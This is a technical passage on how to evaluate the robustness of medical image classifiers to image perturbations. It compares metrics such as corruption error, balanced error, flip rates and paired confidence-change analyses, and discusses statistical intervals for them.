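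The most direct evidence would come from imaging the same subject twice under different conditions. A laboratory can put a glass slide through two scanners, and a clinic can photograph a skin lesion again with the focus slightly off. Repeating an X-ray exposes the patient to more radiation, so testers have to rely on phantoms (dummies made of materials that absorb X-rays like a body) and on retakes that hospitals already hold because the first exposure failed. By the time of a retake the patient has moved and taken another breath, so more than one thing differs between the two images, and the archive contains only faults bad enough for a radiographer to notice. These pairs are too few and differ in too many ways to replace a perturbation suite, but even a few dozen can help set its severity levels, because the tester can measure the blur or noise in the failed exposures and choose levels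 that cover the same range.

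## Measuring how much accuracy is lost

The example suite for chest X-rays produces 62 error rates for each model, in addition to its error rate on clean images. Five models would have 310 such rates, which are hard to compare individually, so researchers average them, usually after adjusting for how hard each perturbation is or how accurate the model was on clean images. These adjustments can reverse a ranking, so it helps to know the denominator used in each score.

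### Corruption error and its relative form

Hendrycks and Dietterich score a model on each corruption $c$ by adding up its error rates $E$ at the five severity levels $s$. They divide the total by the same total for AlexNet, an image network from 2012 that serves as a fixed yardstick:

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The division keeps a very destructive corruption from dominating the average over all corruptions. The relative corruption error counts only the errors that the corruption adds:

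$$\text{relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} (E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}})}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} (E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}})}$$

The table works through both with made-up error rates, in percent, for one corruption.

| | Clean | Levels 1 to 5 | Sum | CE | Relative CE | Mean ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 7, 9, 12, 16, 21 | 65 | 65/130 = 0.50 | 40/55 = 0.73 | 2.60 |
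| Model B | 12 | 13, 14, 16, 18, 24 | 85 | 85/130 = 0.65 | 25/55 = 0.45 | 1.42 |
| AlexNet | 15 | 17, 20, 25, 30, 38 | 130 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.73 |

Model A makes fewer errors than model B on clean images and at every severity level, so its corruption error is lower. But model B has the better relative score, because it was already wrong so often on clean images that corruption added few errors. A hospital choosing between them would want model A.

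The last column is needed because the same name can refer to different formulas. In their 2022 pathology benchmark, Zhang, Sun and colleagues use "corruption error" for the average error over all corruptions and levels, without dividing by AlexNet's error, and "relative corruption error" for that average divided by the clean error. This ratio favours weak models even more. On a balanced two-class task, guessing gives an error of 50%, so the ratio can reach about 3.3 for a classifier with a clean error of 15% and 50 for one with a clean error of 1%.

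AlexNet's results on PatchCamelyon, a dataset of lymph-node patches, are a real example of this effect. AlexNet had the highest clean error of the ten convolutional networks (14.94%) and the second-highest error on perturbed patches (26.87%), but the best relative score (1.80). MobileNetV2 had the lowest clean error (9.68%) and the worst relative score (2.75), although its error on perturbed patches (26.60%) was slightly lower than AlexNet's. A relative score is useful for studying how much damage a perturbation does, but only alongside the plain error rates.

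### Balanced error for rare diagnoses

Plain error is also a weak measure when one diagnosis is much more common than the rest. DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion images in seven classes, has 2,005 test images, of which 1,341 show ordinary moles. A program that answered "mole" every time would be about 67% accurate, as Shehu, Flomo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Promise and Limits of Cross-Architecture Knowledge Distillation for Lightweight Medical Vision Transformers*. Their small network reached 74.26%, yet it never identified a dermatofibroma (a benign skin nodule) and found only 31% of the melanomas.

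Balanced error gives every class the same weight. With $K$ classes, and recall meaning the share of a class's images that the classifier gets right,

$$\text{BE} = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{recall}_k$$

The program that always answers "mole" has a recall of 1 for moles and 0 for the other six classes, so its balanced error is 86%. Shehu and colleagues' network had a balanced error of 57.5%. If a perturbation made that network answer "mole" for every image, its accuracy would drop by only about 7 points, which might seem mild, but its balanced error would rise by 28 points.

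Balanced error is noisier than the overall error rate. DermaMNIST has only 23 test images of dermatofibroma, so each one counts 58 times as much as an image of a mole, and one extra mistake on them raises the balanced error by 0.6 points. Testers should therefore report the recall of each class and the number of images used to calculate it.

Di Salvo and colleagues built balanced error into MedMNIST-C, again with AlexNet as the yardstick. Their main score is the corruption error with BE in place of E, and its relative form is

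$$\text{rBE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} (\text{BE}_{s,c} - \text{BE}_{\text{clean}})}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} (\text{BE}^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - \text{BE}^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}})}$$

Relative balanced error is the ratio of a network's loss in balanced accuracy to AlexNet's, averaged over the corruptions and datasets and scaled so that AlexNet scores 100. Across the 12 datasets, the balanced accuracy of VGG16, another older network, fell by 14.6 points (from 80.5% to 65.9%), while AlexNet's fell by 15.8 (from 78.7% to 62.9%). Yet VGG16's relative balanced error is 114, and the paper describes its performance drop as severe. This is probably because the losses are divided before they are averaged. Where a corruption lowers AlexNet's accuracy by only half a point, a network that loses two points gets a ratio of 4, and a few such ratios can outweigh many cases where the network did better than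 AlexNet. Averaging the losses first and then dividing would give VGG16 a score of 92.

### Flips and random draws

Flip measures compare a model's answers with each other and not with the true label. For $N$ images and a perturbation $c$, the simplest version is the share of predictions that change:

$$\text{flip probability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f(c(x_i)) \neq f(x_i)\big]$$

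Hendrycks and Dietterich use "flip rate" only for this share divided by AlexNet's, although many later papers use it for the share itself. For gradual changes such as a slow tilt, they compare each frame with the one before it, which measures how often the label changes more than how long it stays changed. For example, an image whose label changes once, halfway through 30 frames, counts as a single flip, even though half the frames get a different label from the clean image.

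A hospital can measure how many predictions flip under perturbation using its own unlabelled scans. The flip rate limits how far accuracy can have moved, so if 4% of predictions flip, accuracy can't have changed by more than 4 percentage points. It doesn't show whether accuracy rose or fell, because a flip can also correct an error.

Probabilistic robustness is the chance, mentioned earlier, that a classifier labels an image correctly under a random perturbation. With $\delta$ drawn from a distribution $D$ and $y$ the true label,

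$$\text{PR}(x) = P_{\delta \sim D}\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big)$$

A tester estimates this by drawing, say, 300 perturbations and counting correct predictions. Some descriptions of the measure use "unchanged" predictions instead of correct ones. The two counts are the same when the classifier got the original image right, but they differ for a persistent error, where every prediction is unchanged and none is correct.

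Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark of training methods, avoid the conflict by averaging only over images that the model first classified correctly. They argue that staying "robustly wrong" is not meaningful robustness, and they corrected earlier code that had counted such images. This is sensible for comparing how well correct answers hold up, but it gives each model a different set of test images. On CIFAR-10 photographs with mild noise, a network trained on worst-case perturbations scored 99.63%, compared with 97.64% for a normally trained one. But its clean accuracy was only 83.83%, compared with 94.85%, so its chance of being right both before and after the noise was lower, at about 84% compared with 93%.

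The July 2026 figure for bowel tissue given earlier, 40.20% under motion blur for a network with 90.68% clean accuracy, is meant to follow the same protocol. If it does, the network classified about 36% of the slides correctly both before and after blurring. Its total accuracy on blurred slides could then be anywhere from 36% to 46%, depending on how many of its errors on the clean slides the blur corrected.

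An average can also hide a minority of fragile images, so *PRBench* reports the share of images whose own robustness exceeds a threshold. For the normally trained network, only 89.82% of the correctly classified photographs kept the right label in at least 99% of draws. Checking such a strict threshold takes many draws. Even if an image never fails, a tester needs about 300 draws to be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%. For 10,000 X-rays, that is about three million runs per perturbation.

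### The Perturbation Performance Index

Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, summarise a whole range of strengths in one number. They rescale the strength of a perturbation to a value $\tau$ between 0 and 1, measure the AUC at $L$ evenly spaced strengths, and average:

$$\text{PPI} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \text{AUC}(\tau_l)$$

A PPI of 1 means perfect ranking at every perturbation strength. The index combines initial performance with robustness, so a model with a constant AUC of 0.95 scores the same as one whose AUC falls evenly from 1.0 to 0.9.

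Within each strength limit, the software searches for the version of the perturbation that most degrades the model's performance on that image. The PPI is therefore closer to a measure of worst-case than average-case robustness, even though its formula looks like an average over ordinary image faults, and it is not directly comparable with a corruption error.

Yajnik and colleagues tested two ordinary ResNets and twelve pathology foundation models, which are large networks pre-trained on huge collections of tissue images. They froze each network, trained a separate final layer on top of it for each of four tissue datasets, and applied eleven perturbations to the images.

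| Type of perturbation | Examples | Typical PPI |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-level | noise, brightness, JPEG compression | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Stain and colour | stronger, weaker or mixed dyes | 0.6 to 0.75 |
| Geometric and structural | blur, rotation, crop, zoom | 0.8 to 1.0 |

Values below 0.5 are worse than guessing, which is possible because the search steers images toward the wrong class. The paper attributes the high scores in the last row to the networks' spatial invariance. That may be part of the reason, but the searches also differed in power. For pixel noise, the software could follow the network's gradients and adjust every pixel, while for rotation it could only try angles at random. A fair comparison of noise with rotation would need random draws of both.

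The foundation models generally did better than the ResNets. Increasing size helped only up to a few hundred million parameters, and the models with over a billion parameters were sometimes slightly worse than mid-sized ones.

### Current results and older ones

Shehu and colleagues also ran MedMNIST-C in October 2026, with four training runs per network. The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over all corruptions and severity levels, for a standard ResNet18 and for their own LiteMed-ViT, which has about a fiftieth as many parameters.

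| Images | ResNet18, clean | ResNet18, perturbed | LiteMed-ViT, clean | LiteMed-ViT, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 96.29 | 72.47 | 95.05 | 75.59 |
| Bowel tissue | 90.63 | 79.11 | 89.15 | 77.99 |
| Skin lesions | 76.95 | 72.35 | 74.26 | 71.70 |

On blood cell images, the network that was slightly less accurate on clean images was more accurate on perturbed ones. At the highest severity, ResNet18's accuracy was only 58.81%.

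The skin results look the most robust in large part because two-thirds of the images show moles. ResNet18 was 10 percentage points more accurate than a program that always answers "mole", and the perturbations removed almost half of this advantage. At the highest severity, the study's three other small networks all became less accurate than that program.

On bowel tissue, the two networks kept almost the same share of their clean accuracy, 87.3% and 87.5%. ResNet18's errors increased 2.2-fold and LiteMed-ViT's 2.0-fold. Both ratios are correct, but the networks look more alike on the first, so reporting only one affects how similar they appear.

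The benchmark's images were corrupted at 128 pixels wide, then shrunk to 28 for the network, which probably weakened the effects of the noise and compression. The study usefully counted two networks as different only if the gap between them was statistically significant and larger than 1.05 points, the change Shehu and colleagues had seen when they retrained an identical network. Many published differences in robustness would not meet both conditions.

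Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, examined one source of variation in much more detail. They took 306 models that detect microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of some bowel cancers, and tested them on slides from 738 patients, simulating four staining conditions taken from real laboratories. They measured robustness as the gap between a model's best and worst AUC across these four conditions and the reference condition. This gap ranged from 0.007 to 0.079. Its correlation with the reference AUC was −0.28, so more accurate models tended to have slightly smaller gaps. But accuracy explained only about 8% of the variation in the gap, so a laboratory can't assume that the most accurate model will tolerate a new stain.

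Earlier benchmarks had also found that networks were fragile. In 2022, Zhang, Sun and colleagues reported that corruption roughly doubled the error of most networks on pathology images. In the first MedMNIST-C results, from 2024, ResNet50 lost 19 points of balanced accuracy, while a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, lost only 7. Because the networks tested are now old, these results are better evidence about the size of the problem than about which design to choose today.

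### Losses that differ between patients

A single score for all patients can hide a large loss of accuracy in a small group. Islam and colleagues therefore broke down their stress test results by race and sex for chest X-rays, and by age and sex for skin lesions. They tested two convolutional networks and two transformers.

The AUC usually stayed steady under perturbation in every group, but at a fixed decision threshold, the share of sick patients flagged (the true positive rate) and the share of healthy patients flagged (the false positive rate) often rose or fell together. AUC can stay the same when this happens because it depends only on the order of the scores. For example, if brightening the images adds 1 to every patient's logit for pleural effusion, the order doesn't change, but a healthy patient whose score was 0.40 now has 0.64 and is flagged at a threshold of 0.5. A clinic works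 with a threshold, so it would see many more false alarms even though the model's AUC had not changed.

The transformers' rates were more stable than those of the convolutional networks, although one transformer was much less robust without initial training on ImageNet photographs. The tests also showed disparities for under-represented groups such as Black patients, who made up 7% of the people in the CheXpert X-rays. Training on images with varied brightness, contrast and gamma generally improved robustness, but for some networks it disadvantaged female patients. *FairSAM* (2025) describes a similar conflict in two training methods that performed well on corrupted images overall but left larger differences between demographic groups in how much accuracy each group lost.

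A subgroup test has to separate the perturbation's effect from gaps that already existed between groups. On clean skin images, one of the convolutional networks had an AUC of 0.80 for middle-aged patients and 0.70 for older ones. If the older group's AUC fell to 0.68 after blurring, that would be a poor result, but the blur would have lowered it by only 0.02.

Error bars are also wide for small groups. The CheXpert test split has 38,240 images, of which about 2,700 would come from Black patients. If 2% of those show a particular finding, the true positive rate depends on 54 images, and each extra miss lowers it by nearly 2 points. Several images may also come from one patient, which splitting the data by image ignores. In *Beyond Accuracy*, AlShowarah, Alzyadat and colleagues (2026) split unperturbed breast tissue patches both by patient and by image. Mean accuracy was nearly the same, but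 the standard deviation between test rounds was 3.0 points by patient and only 1.0 by image. Error bars for a perturbation test should therefore come from resampling patients.

### Do the scores predict accuracy at a new hospital?

The 2022 pathology benchmark is the usual evidence that they do. It found a correlation of 0.45 between error on corrupted images and error at new hospitals. The results section reports this figure for LocalTCT, the cervical cell dataset, while the introduction reports it for PatchCamelyon. The results section is more likely to be right because it discusses each dataset in turn.

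Even so, a correlation of 0.45 is weak support. If the 30 points were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.11 to 0.70. But the points are probably ten networks trained three times each, and if the three runs of each network give similar results, the interval widens to about −0.25 to 0.84, which includes zero.

Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) report a more direct test in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*. They trained pneumonia classifiers on X-rays from one make of scanner and tested them on real X-rays from another, matched for age and for the share of pneumonia cases. They then checked which artificial tests predicted the change in performance. Five simple perturbations, including blur and changes in brightness, predicted it poorly. The best of them, a change in sharpness, had a correlation of only 0.30 with the real change.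 This is partly because performance rose when classifiers moved from Philips scanners to IDC ones, and a test that only degrades images will rarely predict an improvement. Each perturbation also had a single fixed strength, and a different strength might have predicted the change better.

Stammel and colleagues propose instead that a generative model redraw each X-ray as the other scanner would have recorded it, with the anatomy largely unchanged. This reached an impressive correlation of 0.93, but the figure makes the method look better than it is. The 18 classifiers fall into two groups of nine, one that lost performance and one that gained, and getting the two directions right is almost enough for a high correlation. Kendall's tau, which depends on how many pairs of classifiers a test puts in the right order, was 0.49, meaning that about 114 of the 153 pairs were ordered correctly. If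 all 81 pairs that cross the two groups were in the right order, only 33 of the other 72 were, which is no better than chance. The redrawn images could therefore be used to predict which change of scanner would reduce performance, but probably not which classifier would lose the least. They did better for a change in patients' recorded sex, with a tau of 0.70, against at most 0.36 for the simple perturbations. The method also needs images from the new scanner to train the generator, although not their diagnoses.

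Averaging over many perturbations may be more reliable than using any single one. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tested models that label every pixel of everyday scenes. Mean scores on artificial and real corruptions correlated strongly, but brightness or fog alone was a weak predictor. It is unknown whether this holds for medical scans. *SURE-VQA* (2024) tested models that answer questions about medical images. On closed questions, they kept up to 96% of their performance under artificial corruption, but only 61% when switched to a new type of question. Realistic shifts often do more damage than artificial corruption suggests, but this one changed the questions, which corrupting an image cannot imitate.

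The threshold problem also appears when a model moves to another hospital. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), when models were tested on X-ray collections they weren't trained on, their F1 score, which depends on the threshold, fell far more than their AUC. They typically still flagged most sick patients but also flagged many healthy ones. A perturbation test that reports only AUC would reveal little of this problem. So a hospital can use perturbation scores to reject a model that fails under mild blur, but it still needs a few hundred labelled images of its own to estimate the model's accuracy and false-alarm rate there.

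### Which images changed, and how sure the model was

Suppose blur reduces a classifier's correct answers from 90 in 100 to 80. It may have made 10 correct answers wrong, or made 20 wrong and corrected 10 that were wrong before. The corruption error is the same in both cases, although the second classifier is much less predictable for an individual patient. A flip count would distinguish the two cases, but it would still combine new errors, corrections, and changes from one wrong diagnosis to another.

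Measures of lost accuracy almost entirely omit confidence. Hendrycks and Dietterich deliberately left predicted probabilities out of their flip measures because models differ in calibration. The 2022 pathology benchmark separately scores whether confidence falls as severity rises, but it pools correct and incorrect predictions. Suppose a classifier labels a pneumonia image "normal" with a confidence of 0.60 before blurring and 0.95 after. The error rate and flip count don't change, and a probabilistic robustness score restricted to initially correct images excludes the image.

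## Measuring correct and incorrect predictions separately

To see how a perturbation affects an individual X-ray, a tester has to compare the classifier's predictions on the clean and perturbed versions. A paired evaluation does this for every image in the test set. The tester can then group the images by whether each prediction was correct before and after the perturbation, and average the change in confidence within each group.

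### Linking the two predictions

The record for each image should hold an image identifier, a patient identifier, the reference diagnosis and the model's logits for all classes. The software saves logits for the clean image and every perturbed copy, and labels each copy's logits with the perturbation, severity level and random seed. Logits are safer than rounded probabilities, because 0.996 and 0.9999 both round to 1.00. For the example suite and 10,000 X-rays, the file has 630,000 rows, which is small.

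The tester should match rows by identifier, not by position in the file. If the software shuffled the images between runs, row 57 may refer to a different patient in each run, and accuracy won't reveal the mistake because it doesn't depend on the order. Running the clean images twice also helps, because any change between those two runs comes from the software, for example from a random component left on by mistake.

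Next, the tester divides the images by the clean result into initially correct and initially wrong, and keeps every image in its group for all perturbations and levels. Regrouping after each perturbation would change who belongs to each group, which can produce a rise in average confidence by itself. For a group $g$ of $n_g$ images, the signed change under perturbation $c$ at severity $s$ is

$$\Delta_g(c,s) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\big[\hat{p}_i(c,s) - \hat{p}_i\big],$$

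where $\hat{p}_i$ is the confidence on the clean image and $\hat{p}_i(c,s)$ the confidence on the perturbed one. A positive value means that confidence rose. Some papers subtract the other way round, so it is worth checking the sign before comparing results.

Each combination of perturbation and level needs its own value, because a rise of 0.09 under blur and a fall of 0.09 under noise would average to zero. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports results this way for 13 models that answer multiple-choice questions about everyday pictures, with 19 corruptions at five levels. It also follows each question across the levels, which distinguishes a correction that appears at level 2 and vanishes at level 3 from one that lasts to level 5.

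### Five outcomes

After perturbation, an initially misclassified image can receive the correct diagnosis, keep its wrong one or receive a different wrong one. Yongda Wei and colleagues therefore divide the two groups further into five outcomes in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*. The table shows these outcomes for an invented test of 200 images under one perturbation at one level. The changes are calculated from unrounded means.

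| Outcome | Clean → perturbed | Images | Clean confidence | Perturbed confidence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained correct | right → right | 150 | 0.94 | 0.88 | −0.06 |
| Harmful flip | right → wrong | 20 | 0.78 | 0.70 | −0.08 |
| Correction | wrong → right | 6 | 0.62 | 0.71 | +0.09 |
| Persistent error | wrong → same wrong class | 20 | 0.70 | 0.79 | +0.09 |
| Changed error | wrong → other wrong class | 4 | 0.55 | 0.60 | +0.05 |
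| All initially correct | | 170 | 0.921 | 0.859 | −0.062 |
| All initially wrong | | 30 | 0.664 | 0.749 | +0.085 |
| All images | | 200 | 0.883 | 0.842 | −0.040 |

When the images are perturbed, accuracy falls from 85% to 78% and overall confidence falls from 0.883 to 0.842. Confidence falls only on the images the classifier initially got right. On those it initially got wrong, confidence rises from 0.664 to 0.749. These images make up just 15% of the test set, so the overall average still falls, and a reader who saw only the overall figures would conclude that the classifier had become less sure as the images got worse, as it should.

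Part of that rise is harmless. Confidence rose on the six corrected images because the classifier switched to the right diagnosis, and these images account for about a fifth of the group's total increase. In another test, corrected images could account for all of it. If confidence on these six had risen from 0.62 to 0.95 and stayed the same on the other 24, the initially misclassified group's mean confidence would still have risen by 0.066, even though the classifier had not become more confident in any wrong answer. Persistent errors therefore need their own line in the results.

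Changed errors should also have a separate line, because changing a wrong label from "normal" to "viral pneumonia" would change the patient's care. They can't occur with only two classes, so X-ray systems that treat each finding as a yes-no question need only four outcomes, in a separate table for each finding.

#### What published totals allow

Most papers don't publish linked predictions, but their totals still limit the possible values of the five counts. With 170 of 200 images classified correctly before the perturbation and 156 after, between 126 and 156 were correct both times, so there were between 14 and 44 harmful flips. Knowing that 30 predictions changed in this test narrows that range to between 14 and 22, and the number of persistent errors is also between 14 and 22. In a two-class test, the two accuracies and the flip rate determine every count exactly.

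In real tests too, overall accuracies only loosely limit how many images a classifier could have gotten right both before and after corruption. Wei and colleagues tested 44 ImageNet classifiers on synthetic corruptions. Based on the overall accuracies alone, the share of images classified correctly both times could fall anywhere in a range that averaged 23 percentage points wide. About 14% of images actually changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

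A flip rate can be just as uninformative without the clean results. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026) had models tell two kinds of brain tumour apart on MRI scans of 90 patients, then reversed the order of the slices. On one type of scan, MedGemma changed its answer for 44 patients. It had originally been right for 43, wrong for 16 and "unsure" for 31, so all 44 changes could have come from the 47 patients it had not diagnosed correctly. The paper therefore also reports the share of initially correct cases that become wrong or unsure. If a classifier can answer "unsure", changes from right to unsure should be counted separately from changes from right to wrong, because they are less dangerous.

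### Three probabilities to follow

So far, "confidence" has meant the probability of the model's top class, and a flip changes which class that is. A tester can also track the probability of the originally predicted class or of the true class. The next table gives one invented image for each outcome, with the same confidences as before. The true diagnosis is always bacterial pneumonia, and the probabilities are listed in the order normal, bacterial, viral.

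| Outcome | Clean | Perturbed | Top class | Originally predicted class | True class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained correct | 0.03, 0.94, 0.03 | 0.08, 0.88, 0.04 | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Harmful flip | 0.15, 0.78, 0.07 | 0.70, 0.22, 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.56 | −0.56 |
| Correction | 0.62, 0.30, 0.08 | 0.20, 0.71, 0.09 | +0.09 | −0.42 | +0.41 |
| Persistent error | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.79, 0.11, 0.10 | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |
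| Changed error | 0.55, 0.30, 0.15 | 0.15, 0.25, 0.60 | +0.05 | −0.40 | −0.05 |

In the harmful flip, confidence in the top class falls only slightly, but confidence in the correct diagnosis falls by 0.56. The correction and the persistent error show the same rise in top-class confidence but opposite results in the other two columns.

The choice of which probability to track can even reverse the result for a whole group. If every image behaved like the one in its row, the 30 initially wrong images would on average gain 0.085 in top-class confidence and lose 0.077 in the probability of their original wrong class, while the probability of the true class would rise by only 0.015. The classifier would therefore become more confident in its answers on these images but less confident in its original errors.

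Every report should include top-class confidence because clinicians see it and triage rules use it. The probability of the originally predicted class measures whether the perturbation strengthened or weakened the first answer. It needs no reference diagnosis, so a hospital can compute it on unlabelled scans. The probability of the true class measures how far the model is from being right. With two classes, it equals 1 minus the confidence on a persistent error, so it adds no information there. With three or more, the confidence and the true-class probability can both rise. For example, if a scan showing bacterial pneumonia is misclassified as normal, the probability of "normal" could go from 0.50 to 0.60 and that of bacterial pneumonia from 0.20 to 0.30, while viral pneumonia drops from 0.30 to 0.10.

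Sui and colleagues use a fourth quantity, the distance between confidence and correctness, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. In the table, the distance rises from 0.22 to 0.70 for the harmful flip and falls from 0.62 to 0.29 for the correction, so higher confidence reduces the distance only when the answer is right. This gives a convenient single score for ranking models, but the average over all images again mixes new errors with old ones. The four groups Sui and colleagues use also put persistent and changed errors together.

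#### Why absolute change is not enough

Some studies measure how much confidence moves and ignore the direction. Kalita and Singh define confidence deviation, one ingredient of their consistency score, as the mean absolute change in top-class confidence over $K$ perturbations:

$$D_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|c_i - c_i^{(k)}\big|$$

Here $c_i$ is the confidence on the clean image and $c_i^{(k)}$ is the confidence after perturbation $k$. In the 200-image test, if each image's confidence changed by the mean for its row, the absolute change would be 0.062 for initially correct images and 0.085 for initially wrong ones. The second group would look slightly less stable than the first, but the absolute values wouldn't show that confidence had fallen in one group and risen in the other. An image can also switch to another class at the same confidence and score close to zero, as Kalita and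 Singh point out.

Random variation alone makes the mean absolute change in confidence positive. If the changes are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.15, their mean absolute size is about 0.12, even though the average confidence is unchanged.

A signed mean can hide large changes in confidence because rises and falls cancel. For example, the mean change is zero if confidence rises by 0.2 on half the persistent errors and falls by 0.2 on the other half, but it is also zero if confidence doesn't change on any of them. Reporting both the mean and the share of images whose confidence rose mostly solves this problem.

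### Errors above the acceptance threshold

A triage system accepts predictions at or above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a person. An accepted error is a wrong prediction that meets the threshold. If the threshold is 0.80, a persistent error whose confidence rises from 0.60 to 0.70 still goes to human review, but one that rises from 0.78 to 0.82 skips it. The average rise in confidence is therefore a poor measure of clinical harm.

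Wei and colleagues set the threshold on separate development images so that the system accepts 80% of its predictions on clean images, and keep it fixed for the perturbed images. This matches a clinic where nobody knows that the scanner has gone slightly out of focus. Adjusting the threshold after the perturbation would instead test how well the classifier still ranks its answers.

Suppose that in the 200-image test the threshold is 0.80 and the number of accepted errors rises from 7 to 18, or from 3.5% to 9% of all images. The system also accepts fewer predictions, 138 instead of 158, so the error rate among accepted predictions rises from 4.4% to 13%. Both rates are useful, because the first reflects how many patients are affected and the second is the risk that any one accepted prediction is wrong.

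The total doesn't show where the new accepted errors came from, and even the five counts may not. Wei and colleagues show this with two images of the same class and a threshold of 0.8. Before perturbation, the probabilities of the true class are 0.9 and 0.6, so both predictions are right but the system accepts only one. Afterwards the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2. The prediction for the image at 0.2 is now wrong with a confidence of 0.8, so the system accepts it. Without image identifiers, we can't tell whether that image started at 0.9 or 0.6, and so whether the system accepted its original prediction.

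| | If 0.9 became 0.6 | If 0.9 became 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image accepted when clean | still right, but now goes to a person | accepted error |
| Image sent to a person when clean | 0.6 became 0.2: accepted error | 0.6 stayed 0.6: still right, still goes to a person |

Both scenarios contain one retained correct prediction, one harmful flip and one accepted error. In the left-hand scenario, the prediction that the system had initially accepted stayed correct but was no longer accepted. In the right-hand scenario, an accepted correct prediction changed to an incorrect one that the system still accepted.

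Wei and colleagues also worked out how much summary counts can narrow such ambiguities. Knowing how many images of each class were classified correctly both times bounds the number of right answers that lose acceptance as tightly as the full five counts do. Separating persistent errors from changed ones narrowed the possible range for the number of trusted right answers that become trusted errors in 195 of the 450 combinations of model and condition they examined. A tester who keeps the linked file can count both events directly.

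### Small numbers of errors

Pairing makes the estimates more precise, because a classifier tends to get an easy image right both times and a hard one wrong both times. In the 200-image test, the 7-point loss of accuracy has a 95% interval of about 2 to 12 points if the tester pairs the results. Treating the clean and perturbed results as two unrelated samples gives an interval of about −1 to 15, which includes no loss. In the ImageNet tests with synthetic corruptions, pairing cut the variance of the estimated accuracy change to about a third. The benefit was smaller on two datasets of images that other researchers had rephotographed from a screen or a print. It nearly vanished under the worst of those conditions, where the classifiers misclassified almost every image.

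A good classifier makes few errors and medical test sets are often small, so even with pairing, the mean change in confidence on errors can be imprecise. In the invented test, the 20 persistent errors have a mean rise of 0.09. If the individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% interval for the mean runs from 0.02 to 0.16. For the six corrections, with the same mean and standard deviation, it runs from −0.07 to 0.25. Narrowing the interval for persistent errors to ±0.03 would take about 100 of them, or about 1,000 test images at the rate in this example. A more accurate classifier would need more images.

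The choice of interval method matters at these sample sizes. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) simulated thousands of medical test sets to see how often common 95% intervals contain the true value. For a proportion based on 10 cases, such as the share of errors that persist, the Wilson interval contained it close to 95% of the time. The percentile bootstrap, which resamples the data many times and takes the middle 95% of the results, did so 91% of the time. With more than about 25 cases, the difference hardly mattered. For the mean of a segmentation score over 10 cases, the ordinary $t$ interval reached 92.5% and bootstrap methods 88 to 89%. Mean changes in confidence probably behave similarly, although the study did not test them. The study also found that BCa, the default bootstrap in SciPy, fails badly for medians, so the percentile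 version is a better choice for reporting a median change.

Of the 30 initially wrong images, 20 kept their wrong class, which gives a Wilson interval of 49% to 81%. With so few cases, counts are less misleading than percentages. *Reliability-Centered Evaluation of Sparse Longitudinal CT Lesion-Size Forecasting with Conformal Interval Calibration* (2026), whose test set has 38 lesion histories from 26 patients, reports results as fractions such as 37/38. It also doesn't count repeated training runs as additional test cases. Perturbed copies shouldn't be counted as additional cases either, because 62 versions of one X-ray still come from one patient.

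#### Resampling patients

Those intervals assume independent images, but images of one patient share anatomy and disease, and the classifier often makes the same error on them. André and colleagues warn that ignoring this generally makes intervals too narrow. The usual remedy is a patient-cluster bootstrap. *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) describes the procedure, which draws patients at random with replacement and keeps all the images of each patient drawn.

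For a perturbation test, each draw must also keep the clean and perturbed predictions together. If $P_b$ is the list of patients in draw $b$, $I(j)$ the set of patient $j$'s images with the outcome of interest, and $d_i$ the change in confidence on image $i$, the mean for that draw is

$$\hat{\Delta}^{(b)} = \frac{\sum_{j \in P_b}\sum_{i \in I(j)} d_i}{\sum_{j \in P_b} |I(j)|}.$$

*Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) uses a formula of this kind to compare two methods of editing X-rays. It draws 5,000 samples of patients with replacement, so a patient drawn twice in a sample counts twice. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results.

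Test sets often contain several images from the same patient or video. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) grouped its 681 colonoscopy test images into 273 video sequences, or about 2.5 images each. If the 20 persistent errors came from 8 patients, and the confidence changes within a patient had a correlation of 0.6, the 20 images would carry about as much information as 10 or 11 independent ones. The interval for the rise in confidence would widen to about −0.02 to 0.20, so the test would no longer show that confidence had risen. With only 8 patients, the bootstrap interval is likely to be too narrow, so it is better to state the number of patients and call the result tentative.

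#### Many comparisons

The example suite yields 62 average changes for persistent errors alone. If no perturbation had an effect, about 3 of the 62 would still reach significance at the 5% level by chance, and testing five models would produce about 15 such false results. A paper could then report the largest rise as a real effect.

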